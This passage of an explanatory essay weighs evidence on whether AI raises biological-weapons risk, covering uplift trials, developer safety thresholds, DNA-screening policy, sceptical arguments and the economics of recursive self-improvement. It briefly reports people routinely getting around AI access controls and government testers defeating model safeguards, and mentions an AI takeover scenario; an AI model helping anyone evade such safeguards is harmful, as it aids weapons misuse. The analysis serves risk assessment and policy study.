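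Trained people are harder to compare because a new postdoctoral researcher and a professor with twenty years' experience may both count as experts. Critics of the novice trials therefore suggest testing each expert twice, on different tasks of similar difficulty, once with AI and once without. Half would use AI first so that practice doesn't distort the result. Anthropic has run its own tests with PhD-level biologists, and according to Moulange, the benefit from AI grew with successive models.

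Company records give some evidence of who would actually try to misuse AI, which laboratory studies cannot show. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that between December and August it had disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that two of the cases involved researchers who wanted help with gain-of-function work, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Anthropic saw the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are linked to significant research with both peaceful and military uses and routinely get around its access controls, but not as a sign of imminent attacks.

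These cases fit Moulange's view better than the picture of a disturbed loner. But there are only five cases, and Anthropic acknowledged that intent is hard to establish. Its records also can't include anyone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer.

### What the developers have declared

AI companies have formal thresholds for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, and several of their models have crossed one or come close enough to be treated as if they had. In May 2025 Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for Claude Opus 4. These protections include tighter security against theft of the model and stronger barriers to weapons-related use. Anthropic's policy required them for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon of mass destruction. The company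 had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but activated them because it could no longer rule the possibility out.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology. Under the company's rules, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI called the designation a precaution and said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could give novices that help.

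In its 2026 system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. If both judgements are right, the models can make existing weapons more accessible but can't yet do much to help create new ones. That would support the view that the main danger is misuse of existing AI, since the more exotic weapons in the self-improvement scenarios fall mainly under CB-2.

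These declarations are decisions under uncertainty, though people often read them as findings of danger. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could seriously help a terrorist. It might reasonably add safeguards even though it thinks the model is probably harmless. A precautionary designation therefore shows that the company considers the chance too high to ignore. It doesn't show that the model has made anyone more able to cause an outbreak, let alone that someone has used it to cause one.

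Outside confirmation is scarce because the companies design many of the tests, control access to the versions without safeguards and decide how much to publish. The UK's AI Security Institute does test frontier models, and Moulange says its specialists now take hours instead of minutes to defeat the best safeguards. But that time measures only how hard it is to obtain a forbidden answer, which might still be of little use in a laboratory.

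### Do developers gain from the alarm?

A company that calls its product dangerously capable is also advertising it, and may hope for rules that smaller competitors will struggle to meet. Outsiders therefore have reason to discount what developers say about biological risk, particularly when they can't repeat the tests.

Developers do, however, spend money on preventing misuse. Amodei reports that the filters that block weapons-related answers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some Anthropic models. The filters also annoy customers. According to the Hindustan Times, those on Claude Fable 5 blocked many ordinary biology questions until an update in August 2026 cut the false alarms by about 85%. Anthropic said at the time that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, a claim that serves equally well as a warning and as a sales pitch. The expense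 of the filters suggests that the company believes at least part of its own warning, though fear of lawsuits or bad publicity could also explain the spending.

Another way to allow for self-interest is to look at people who don't sell AI. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. According to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), the letter's main organisers were two American think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) also lists former national security officials, leading biologists and executives of companies that make DNA as signatories. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, signed too, although he is known for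 criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

The AI companies' interests alone don't easily explain such a broad coalition, but self-interest still plays a part. Screening would cost the AI companies very little, because DNA suppliers would do the work. Many of the largest suppliers already screen voluntarily, so a law would impose the same expense on their less careful competitors. There are many such competitors if an MIT study that Amodei cites is representative. In that study, 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled a test order that contained the sequence of a dangerous virus.

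The letter is also cautious in its claims about AI. The signatories call the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and write that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". They agree that AI is improving rapidly and see a real possibility that it will erode the knowledge barriers to biological weapons. Kapoor's signature is therefore good evidence that even sceptics support screening, but much weaker evidence that they think existing AI is dangerous.

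Governments have also begun to spend money. In October, the British government announced a new independent non-profit with £100 million of public funding (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). It will start by working on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Both would also help against natural diseases, so the government could have funded this work without believing that AI misuse is the main danger.

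OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, largely in computing, access to their models and technical support. Credits for a company's own product cost it less than the same sum in cash, and they encourage the laboratory to build its work around that product. The companies and the government also share personnel. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the laboratory on Anthropic's behalf, had previously advised the Prime Minister on AI (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). The laboratory may still be a good idea, but these ties make the announcement a poor independent check on the developers' claims.

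In a July progress report on the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), the government had already said that advances in AI, DNA synthesis and laboratory automation give more people the skills and knowledge for high-risk research at low cost, which creates new opportunities for hostile actors. The report did not separate AI's contribution from that of the other technologies.

A survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked more specifically about AI. Bettelheim and Owens report that 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. The experts' main concern was that AI would make these weapons easier for less skilled people and states to develop. But the 70% combines experts who think AI already increases the risk with those who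 expect it to soon, so it doesn't show how many are worried about existing AI.

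## The case that both warnings outrun the evidence

Some critics think people in both camps are far more confident than the evidence allows. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has argued at length against both the intelligence explosion and high estimates of biological risk. Scholars of past weapons programmes and researchers who review AI safety studies also have doubts, mainly about the warnings of misuse.

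### Can intelligence keep accelerating?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then quickly go far beyond it. The writers he answers imagine machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than the average person, so a few years of fast progress wouldn't be enough to prove them right. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

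Growth that looks unstoppable often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad thinks AI progress will slow for several reasons, the first being that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but their research became eighteen times less productive, so they had to spend vastly more on it. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because they too would make the easy discoveries first.

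Bottlenecks could also hold AI back. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Chip factories, mines and power stations take time to build, and the best transistors are already only about ten atoms across. More computing power also doesn't bring proportionally more intelligence. The best circuits had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

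The best reply is that r, the returns to research effort, may be above 1 even as ideas become harder to find, in which case effort grows faster than the problems get harder. Suppose AI does all its own research, and each improvement doubles the amount of research it can do. If each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, r is above 1 and each takes 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 times as long. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 9, and the first ten take less than four years in total. But if each improvement takes 2.5 times as much work as the one before, r is below 1, each takes 1.25 times as long, and the tenth alone takes more than seven years.

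The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a similar argument about economic growth. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, they find explosive growth "hard to avoid" even on cautious assumptions. The article questions this result, partly because it requires new knowledge to fully offset the diminishing returns from adding machines and workers.

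Thorstad knows that such models exist. He argues that people who predict an explosion have to show that progress would keep accelerating through many rounds of improvement, and that evidence from a single moment can't show this. He doesn't claim that an explosion is impossible. The same objection applies to Anthropic's report that AI now does about a quarter of the company's research with little supervision, since that figure doesn't measure how hard later improvements would be. His standard is hard to meet, however, because nobody can observe sustained acceleration before it happens.

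Thorstad is also attacking a stronger claim than the one the biological warning depends on. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade doesn't require machines thousands of times more intelligent than people, and Thorstad sets aside weaker claims about economic growth. If he is right, the takeover in *AI 2027* becomes much less plausible, but AI could still speed up biology enough to be dangerous.

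### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that even very capable AI might change the world slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. After someone invents a better model, companies have to build useful products around it, and people have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because their owners had to reorganise the buildings and the work.

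This is more reassuring about a takeover than about misuse. A hospital may need years to approve a new system, but an attacker needs nobody's approval, and one successful attacker could be enough.

On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't make a useful model that is impossible to misuse, because the model often lacks the context that shows whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email might be marketing or a scam. They would therefore put most of the protection at the point where an attacker tries to use the model's output. Email filters, for instance, stop scams whether a person or a model wrote them.

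The biological equivalent would be screening DNA orders, so Kapoor's signature on the letter to Congress is consistent with his scepticism. But the comparison with email has limits, because an email filter that misses one scam in a hundred is still very useful, while a single missed outbreak could be a catastrophe.

### One chance in thirty

Toby Ord, who also wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, made the best-known high estimate of biological risk in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. He defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, which is far worse than an outbreak that kills 100,000 people.

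In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), Thorstad searches Ord's chapter for an argument for the larger number. He finds mostly undisputed facts: biotechnology is spreading, dangerous microbes have escaped from laboratories, and the Soviet Union had an enormous weapons programme. None of these shows that a disease could end civilisation. The US government commissioned a thousand-page report on gain-of-function research, and the worst outbreak it modelled killed 80 million people. Biologists have confirmed only one mammal extinction caused by disease, that of a rat species on Christmas Island.

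Like Amodei, Ord also fears that people with the motive will gain the means, and his main example is Aum Shinrikyo. Thorstad denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity, and adds that even if it did, the motive would not show that such a group could soon acquire the means.

One reader replied that Thorstad was using evidence about the present to answer a claim about the future. Amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than in 2023, and nobody can have data on it yet. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the lack of evidence proves Ord wrong, but it doesn't support choosing 1 in 30 over 1 in 300. Another reader pointed out that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, and found Ord's figure "ad hoc and opaque".

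Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical is also poorly supported. He can quote specialists who think people exaggerate the danger, but nobody knows how typical they are. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found only three relevant surveys. The first surveyed 12 graduate students recruited through groups already worried about existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute invited about 1,500 experts to take the second, but only 46 finished. The third had 13 respondents, who were significantly concerned about engineered diseases but slightly more concerned about natural ones.

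The few numbers that exist don't clearly support either man. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median biorisk expert gave a 1% chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen, while the median superforecaster gave 0.01%. The expert figure is about a third of Ord's, although his also counts permanent collapse. The superforecaster figure is more than 300 times lower than Ord's.

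### What past weapons programmes found difficult

The Soviet programme employed about 9,000 scientists at its height, but an expert whom Thorstad quotes concluded that in twenty years it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that such programmes struggled mainly because of problems with skills and organisation, and much less because they lacked information or equipment.

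Her main example is a weapon that scientists at a Russian institute designed for production at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The staff there had samples and detailed written instructions, but they couldn't produce the weapon until some of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years. The whole effort took five years, and the result differed from the original.

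Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that tacit knowledge goes beyond an individual's manual skill. A team that has worked together for years knows things that no single member knows, and much of that knowledge disappears when the team breaks up. How a team is managed also affects whether people notice mistakes and learn from them. An AI assistant might coach an individual through a procedure without supplying any of this, and a beginner might not notice when the assistant's advice was wrong.

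Secrecy makes the problem worse, because people who fear detection can't organise their work in the way that best helps them learn. Aum Shinrikyo tried to make a biological weapon and failed. Ouagrham-Gormley notes that even the threat of an inspection or a police visit could make the Iraqi, Soviet and Aum programmes stop work or move equipment.

Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess biological threats, argues in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* that analysts concentrate on what a technology makes possible and neglect the people and institutions that have to make it work. Biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience told Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, that AI might not make weapons much easier to produce in the near term. In her follow-up, *Tacit Knowledge*, she argues that laboratory skill comes from working with a mentor.

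But past programmes may be a poor guide to future attackers. The Soviet military wanted weapons it could produce in bulk and rely on in war. Someone who wants to start an epidemic may not need anything so dependable, and a small group might not have the organisational problems of a large programme.

### Is inexperience much protection?

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness and tests AI models, published a direct reply in October 2026. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues, argues that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that vary widely in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a completely new failure takes years.

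They agree with the sceptics that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they think the simplest route to causing harm requires only basic skills, so inexperience offers little protection. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students, including teenagers, enter an international engineering biology competition each year.

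Those figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers, equipment and colleagues, so the figures don't show how well someone would learn alone and in secret. In a 2025 trial, few beginners completed the core laboratory tasks, with or without AI. The claim about the simplest route matters more, but outsiders can't easily check it because nobody can responsibly publish the details.

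Jasper Götting, another SecureBio researcher, told Transformer that his team was shocked when an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. He suggested that people may call such knowledge tacit because they need years of experience to hold so many scattered facts in mind. A language model can draw on those facts without that experience, which weakens the claim that AI can't help with tacit knowledge. This argument doesn't apply to manual skill or to knowledge that exists only within a team.

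Jia and colleagues' argument weakens the case for blaming AI. If beginners could always learn the necessary skills within months, something else must explain why attacks are so rare, and AI coaching in those skills would remove only a small obstacle. AI might still raise the risk by helping with planning and judgement or, as Sandbrink suggested, by encouraging more people to try.

A longer trial could settle part of the disagreement. Researchers could ask beginners to complete a long series of harmless tasks that depend on each other, working for several months in an unfamiliar laboratory without a teacher, and give half of them AI. If most people in both groups succeeded, SecureBio would be right that inexperience offers little protection. If only the AI group succeeded, inexperience would be a real barrier, but one that AI removes. If almost everyone failed, Ouagrham-Gormley's case would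 be stronger. A further trial could compare newly formed teams with established ones, since she thinks much of the necessary knowledge belongs to teams. Neither trial could show how closely the harmless tasks resembled a real attack.

### How good were the early studies?

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (late 2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the research on chatbots and biological design tools and concluded that the available evidence didn't support popular fears about either.

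They found only four experiments on whether chatbots help people plan an attack. In the first, three small groups of students used chatbots, but no group used the internet alone, so the experiment couldn't show whether chatbots added anything. RAND, an American research organisation, included an internet-only group in its study of 45 people and found no significant benefit from AI. OpenAI also found no significant benefit among 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 undergraduates. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but didn't fully describe its methods. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in all three later studies. None of the four tested whether anyone could do the laboratory work.

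Researchers have since addressed some of these complaints. The 2025 trial gave 153 participants real laboratory tasks and included a comparison group that used the internet. Peppin and colleagues also wanted research on the whole chain from intention to release, but much less has changed there. Götting told Transformer in early 2026 that researchers still knew less about the operational side of an attack than about the laboratory side.

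Peppin and colleagues sometimes treat the early experiments as more reassuring than their own criticisms justify. A study too small to detect a danger is usually too small to rule one out. If AI doubled people's chance of success at a task from 10% to 20%, an experiment with 50 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. Commercial interests could also influence this side of the debate. Several of the review's authors worked at Cohere or Mistral, which sell language models and might benefit if governments worried less about them.

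Peppin and colleagues pointed out that AlphaFold's predicted protein structures were often less useful for drug design than structures determined by experiment. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (March 2025), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that AI tools could design relatively simple things, such as individual molecules and some toxins, but that no existing tool could design a new virus from scratch. They also thought developers lacked the data to train such a tool.

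Part of that conclusion soon needed qualifying. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models had generated complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the genomes produced working viruses in the laboratory. The designs were based on a well-studied natural virus, and the team had kept viruses that infect humans out of the training data. The result therefore shows that AI can help design a whole simple virus, but not that it can invent a human disease.

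Making such a disease spread widely and kill most of its victims would be harder still. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina explains that viruses tend to be either highly lethal or highly contagious, and that this trade-off is very hard to overcome. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of extinction, but a weaker reason to doubt that an outbreak could kill 100,000 people, since COVID-19 killed millions even though most people who caught it survived.

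### Unlikely or unknown?

Sceptics often argue both that a biological catastrophe is very unlikely and that the evidence can't support any estimate of its probability. Someone who accepts the second claim can't also be confident that the risk is low.

The historical record leaves the risk of a biological catastrophe uncertain. Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is what prevents them. No known deliberate outbreak since 1945 has killed 100,000 people. If the chance of such an outbreak had been 0.1% a year, the probability of 80 years without one would have been 92%. At 1% a year, it would still have been 45%. The record is consistent with both rates, and neither calculation accounts for new technology.

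Thorstad mostly holds the first doubt. In the podcast episode *#18 David Thorstad*, Pierson and Gibert asked him what makes a claim "extraordinary". He replied that he simply means implausible, and that people disagree about what is implausible mostly because they start from different assumptions. His own include the observation that species with large, scattered populations rarely die out, which is relevant to extinction but hardly to smaller catastrophes.

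Thorstad also objects to how people reason about dangers they can't study. Scientists have examined asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change and found little risk of extinction from them, so people who expect a catastrophe now put most of the probability on engineered disease and advanced AI. Pierson and Gibert suggest this might be reasonable, because nobody can rule those dangers out. Thorstad agrees that any large risk would have to come from them, but he thinks people should lower their estimates for these dangers too, because so many earlier frightening claims have failed.

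That would be reasonable if all the claims came from the same habit of exaggeration, but less so if they were independent, since asteroid orbits have no bearing on viruses. Thorstad also complained that when he pressed effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good) for a detailed argument, they said that publishing one would be dangerous. They may be right, but outsiders then can't check whether the argument exists.

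The two doubts can lead to different spending decisions. Thorstad supports preparing for pandemics and credits effective altruists with warning about them before COVID-19. But once he removes the risk of extinction from the calculation, he thinks preventing malaria may do more good. Someone who considers the risk unknown has less reason to favor malaria prevention and more reason to fund research that would narrow the uncertainty.

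## Would self-improving AI speed up biology?

The argument that self-improving AI could lead to biological catastrophe assumes that AI research will accelerate itself and that biology will then accelerate too. Researchers can already study both assumptions, and one could be true without the other. A software developer can often test an idea within hours, while a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow.

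### Is AI research accelerating itself?

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth set out the condition for runaway progress in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought. They define r, the returns to research effort, as the number of times software performance doubles each time cumulative research doubles. With AI doing all the research on a fixed number of chips, progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1. If one doubling of performance takes 12 months, the next takes about 9.5 months when r is 1.5 and about 16 months when r is 0.7.

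Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain how to estimate r from two growth rates:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given standard. For example, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. Research effort includes staff, chips for experiments and the computing power used to run AI systems that do research.

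Nobody knows either rate well. Suppose research effort triples every year, roughly in line with estimates of how fast the leading companies have added staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. On a logarithmic scale, the lowest estimate gives an r of about 0.4 and the highest an r of about 2.1. An estimate in between, threefold a year, gives exactly 1. The existing data therefore can't show whether AI research would accelerate or slow down once people stopped contributing.

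People still do much of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by how much a better model adds to research effort and by how much a more efficient algorithm improves the model. If the product exceeds 1, progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added more staff or chips, which the paper calls a "self-sustaining acceleration".

Cunningham and colleagues quantify the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests into one scale. They calculate that to meet the condition, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents launched, based on how much AI is reported to help engineers. Over ten points, a 9% gain compounds to about 2.4-fold and a 15% gain to about fourfold. They conclude that the feedback loops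 are "not currently strong enough", but they think the gain per point has been rising.

Two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. They consider several reasons an acceleration might fade, such as a shortage of data or chips, but find none of the evidence overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper is therefore good evidence against claims that an explosion has already begun, but weak evidence about 2028.

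The share of Anthropic's AI research work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026, according to ratings produced by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also reported that it found no sustained doubling in the speed of its progress, which is compatible with the 26% figure. Even if the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the company's research time and now took none, research would go only 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to eliminate half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that fully autonomous self-improvement has not arrived and is "not inevitable", but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

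Watching the pace of progress may not settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. The number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. Above 1, each improvement has compounding effects on later generations of AI. A developer could pass that threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration. Progress could also be very fast below the threshold, for instance because companies were buying more chips.

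Those chips are another possible bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs. The rest went on experiments and other work that never directly became a product. If AI researchers had to queue for chips, they would be a little like biologists queuing for a microscope. But better models bring in revenue that companies can spend on more chips, and this further feedback loop could keep progress going.

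Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that models will become central to AI development, but predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding more agents and computing power will bring more waste and repetition. This is an informed observer's forecast, and the friction is hard to measure from outside a company.

Even a real acceleration might not extend to biology. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad abilities useful in the rest of the economy. AI might improve very quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and parts of mathematics, and much more slowly at everything else. Much of biology is in the slower group because checking an answer often requires an experiment. A company could then have an AI that was superhuman at designing AI but only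 moderately better than its predecessor at designing biology experiments. Cunningham and colleagues think the gains might eventually extend to work that is harder to check, but nobody knows how long that would take.

### When might it happen?

Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive differ by two decades, partly because they describe different events. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, more than twenty researchers wrote in September 2026 that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated in April that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months. At that rate, the tasks become six to eight times longer each year.

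In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much more demanding milestone: AI outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Both sets of dates could be right, since an AI might do months of AI research long before it could outperform a very good lawyer, teacher and diplomat. An intelligence explosion needs only the research ability, so the later dates don't rule one out before 2030. But the early dates depend on extending a trend in software tasks, and they are little help in predicting when laboratory work will speed up.

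### How much does extra intelligence help?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits of powerful AI, Amodei asks how much a task improves when intelligence increases and everything else stays the same. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence", borrowing an idea from economics. For example, an air force needs both pilots and planes, so hiring more pilots achieves little once it runs out of planes.

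He expects several things to limit the returns. Cells and animals take time to grow, the necessary data may not exist, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits slow people down, and the laws of physics can't be changed. But he thinks very capable AI would find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by inventing better laboratory methods.

He forecasts that powerful AI could speed up biology at least tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress happen in 5 to 10. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. He assumes that the AI would not only analyse data but also plan and direct research, by controlling robots or telling people which experiments to run.

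Amodei supports the forecast with the history of discoveries such as CRISPR, a gene-editing method adapted from the immune systems of bacteria. Biologists had known about the bacterial system since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. If they lacked an idea, more intelligence might have produced the method much earlier. That is plausible for CRISPR, but Amodei chose the example with hindsight. Other discoveries had to wait for a new instrument, and he doesn't establish how many were delayed by the lack of an idea and how many by the lack of an instrument.

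Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the most a project can speed up when only part of it gets faster. It is the same calculation as the one for Anthropic's 26%. If thinking takes 20% of a project's time and bench work, the physical part of an experiment, takes the other 80%, then AI that makes the thinking instantaneous makes the project 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. The table gives the result for other projects, along with the improvement in bench work needed to make the whole project ten times as fast.

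| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking becomes instantaneous | Speed-up in bench work needed to reach tenfold overall |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 8 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | none |

If bench work gets no faster, these figures hold however intelligent the AI is. For Amodei's forecast of a tenfold speedup to come true, bench work would also have to become faster, unless biologists already spend nine-tenths of their time thinking.

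One reply is that better thinking reduces the bench work. A scientist who understands a problem well can skip experiments that a less capable colleague would need. AI could also run many experiments in parallel and operate robots through the night. Suppose a project takes a year of thinking and a year of bench work. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous and needs only a quarter of the experiments, the project takes three months instead of two years, an eightfold speedup. Researchers have begun to test whether AI can do this.

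### Can AI choose the right experiment?

The most direct test is *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark from Gamow Labs, a company that sells data on biological experiments. It contains 20 real decisions from the records of laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. For each one, an AI agent received the records that existed at the time and had to commit to a next step. The researchers then compared its answer with the laboratory's actual decision, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria per task.

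The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents were better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing new ones. Overall, the five agents met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

In one task, a compound had caused an unusually strong early signal in dying cells, but nobody knew whether the signal was killing them. Four of the five agents designed the right experiment to find out but ranked it second. When Reilly and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to rank first the experiment that could tell "a cause from a bystander", its score on the task rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. They gave the model similar one-sentence hints for four other decisions that every agent had got wrong, and it made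 the right decision each time.

The hints suggest that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it. That might be easier to fix than a lack of knowledge, so scores may soon improve. But somebody who already knew the answer wrote the hints, and a scientist facing an open question has no such help. For now, the results are consistent with an expert choosing the experiments and the AI helping to interpret them.

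The benchmark is also harsher than it looks, because the researchers reworked any task that a model passed too easily, which pushes scores down. They treat the laboratory's decision as the right answer, but the laboratory could have been wrong, in which case an agent with a better idea would have lost marks. Each agent attempted each task only once. Gamow Labs also has a commercial reason to find a gap that more data could fill.

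OpenAI reports much better results in a neighbouring field. *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes 99 problems taken from published research on potential medicines. GPT-6 Astra, which had met 41% of the criteria in LabBench, earned 83.3% of the available credit on these problems. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, earned 84.5%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2%. The two benchmarks are marked differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Some of the published papers may also have been in the models' training data, whereas LabBench uses private records. Even on OpenAI's problems, GPT-6 Astra was worse at selecting compounds and predicting their numerical properties than at reconstructing molecules and explaining evidence.

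Unpublished results provide a fairer test because they can't be in a model's training data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI built from 21 private experiments by seven academics. The model is given a description of an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a given hypothesis. Reliable estimates would let scientists skip many experiments. However, with only 21 experiments, someone answering yes or no by coin toss would get at least 14 right almost one time in ten.

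### Robots and parallel experiments

Automated laboratories are already good at running large numbers of similar experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. The model designed experiments, the robots carried them out, and the model used the results to design more. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and reduced the cost of making it by 40%.

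That is an average of 6,000 experiments per round, far more than a person could do by hand. But the rounds still had to run one after another, because the model needed the results of each to plan the next. The problem also suited robots, because the experiments were quick and differed only in their ingredients. A study of ageing in mice would gain much less, because studying more mice at once doesn't make them age faster.

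Other systems have managed a wider range of physical tasks. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, in which AI agents control a two-armed robot. BioMARS grew and maintained cells about as well as people working by hand, and it could detect errors in its own procedure. In other experiments, an OpenAI model wrote the instructions for a robot that assembled pieces of DNA, and the resulting sequences were correct. These results show that AI can run some routine procedures, but not that it can equip a laboratory or deal with a broken machine.

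AI can also improve the procedures themselves. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found changes that made one method of copying DNA 79 times more efficient. How much this speeds up a whole project depends on how much of the project's time that step takes. If the step took 2%, eliminating it entirely would make the project only about 2% faster. The gain would be larger if the old method had failed so often that scientists couldn't finish the project.

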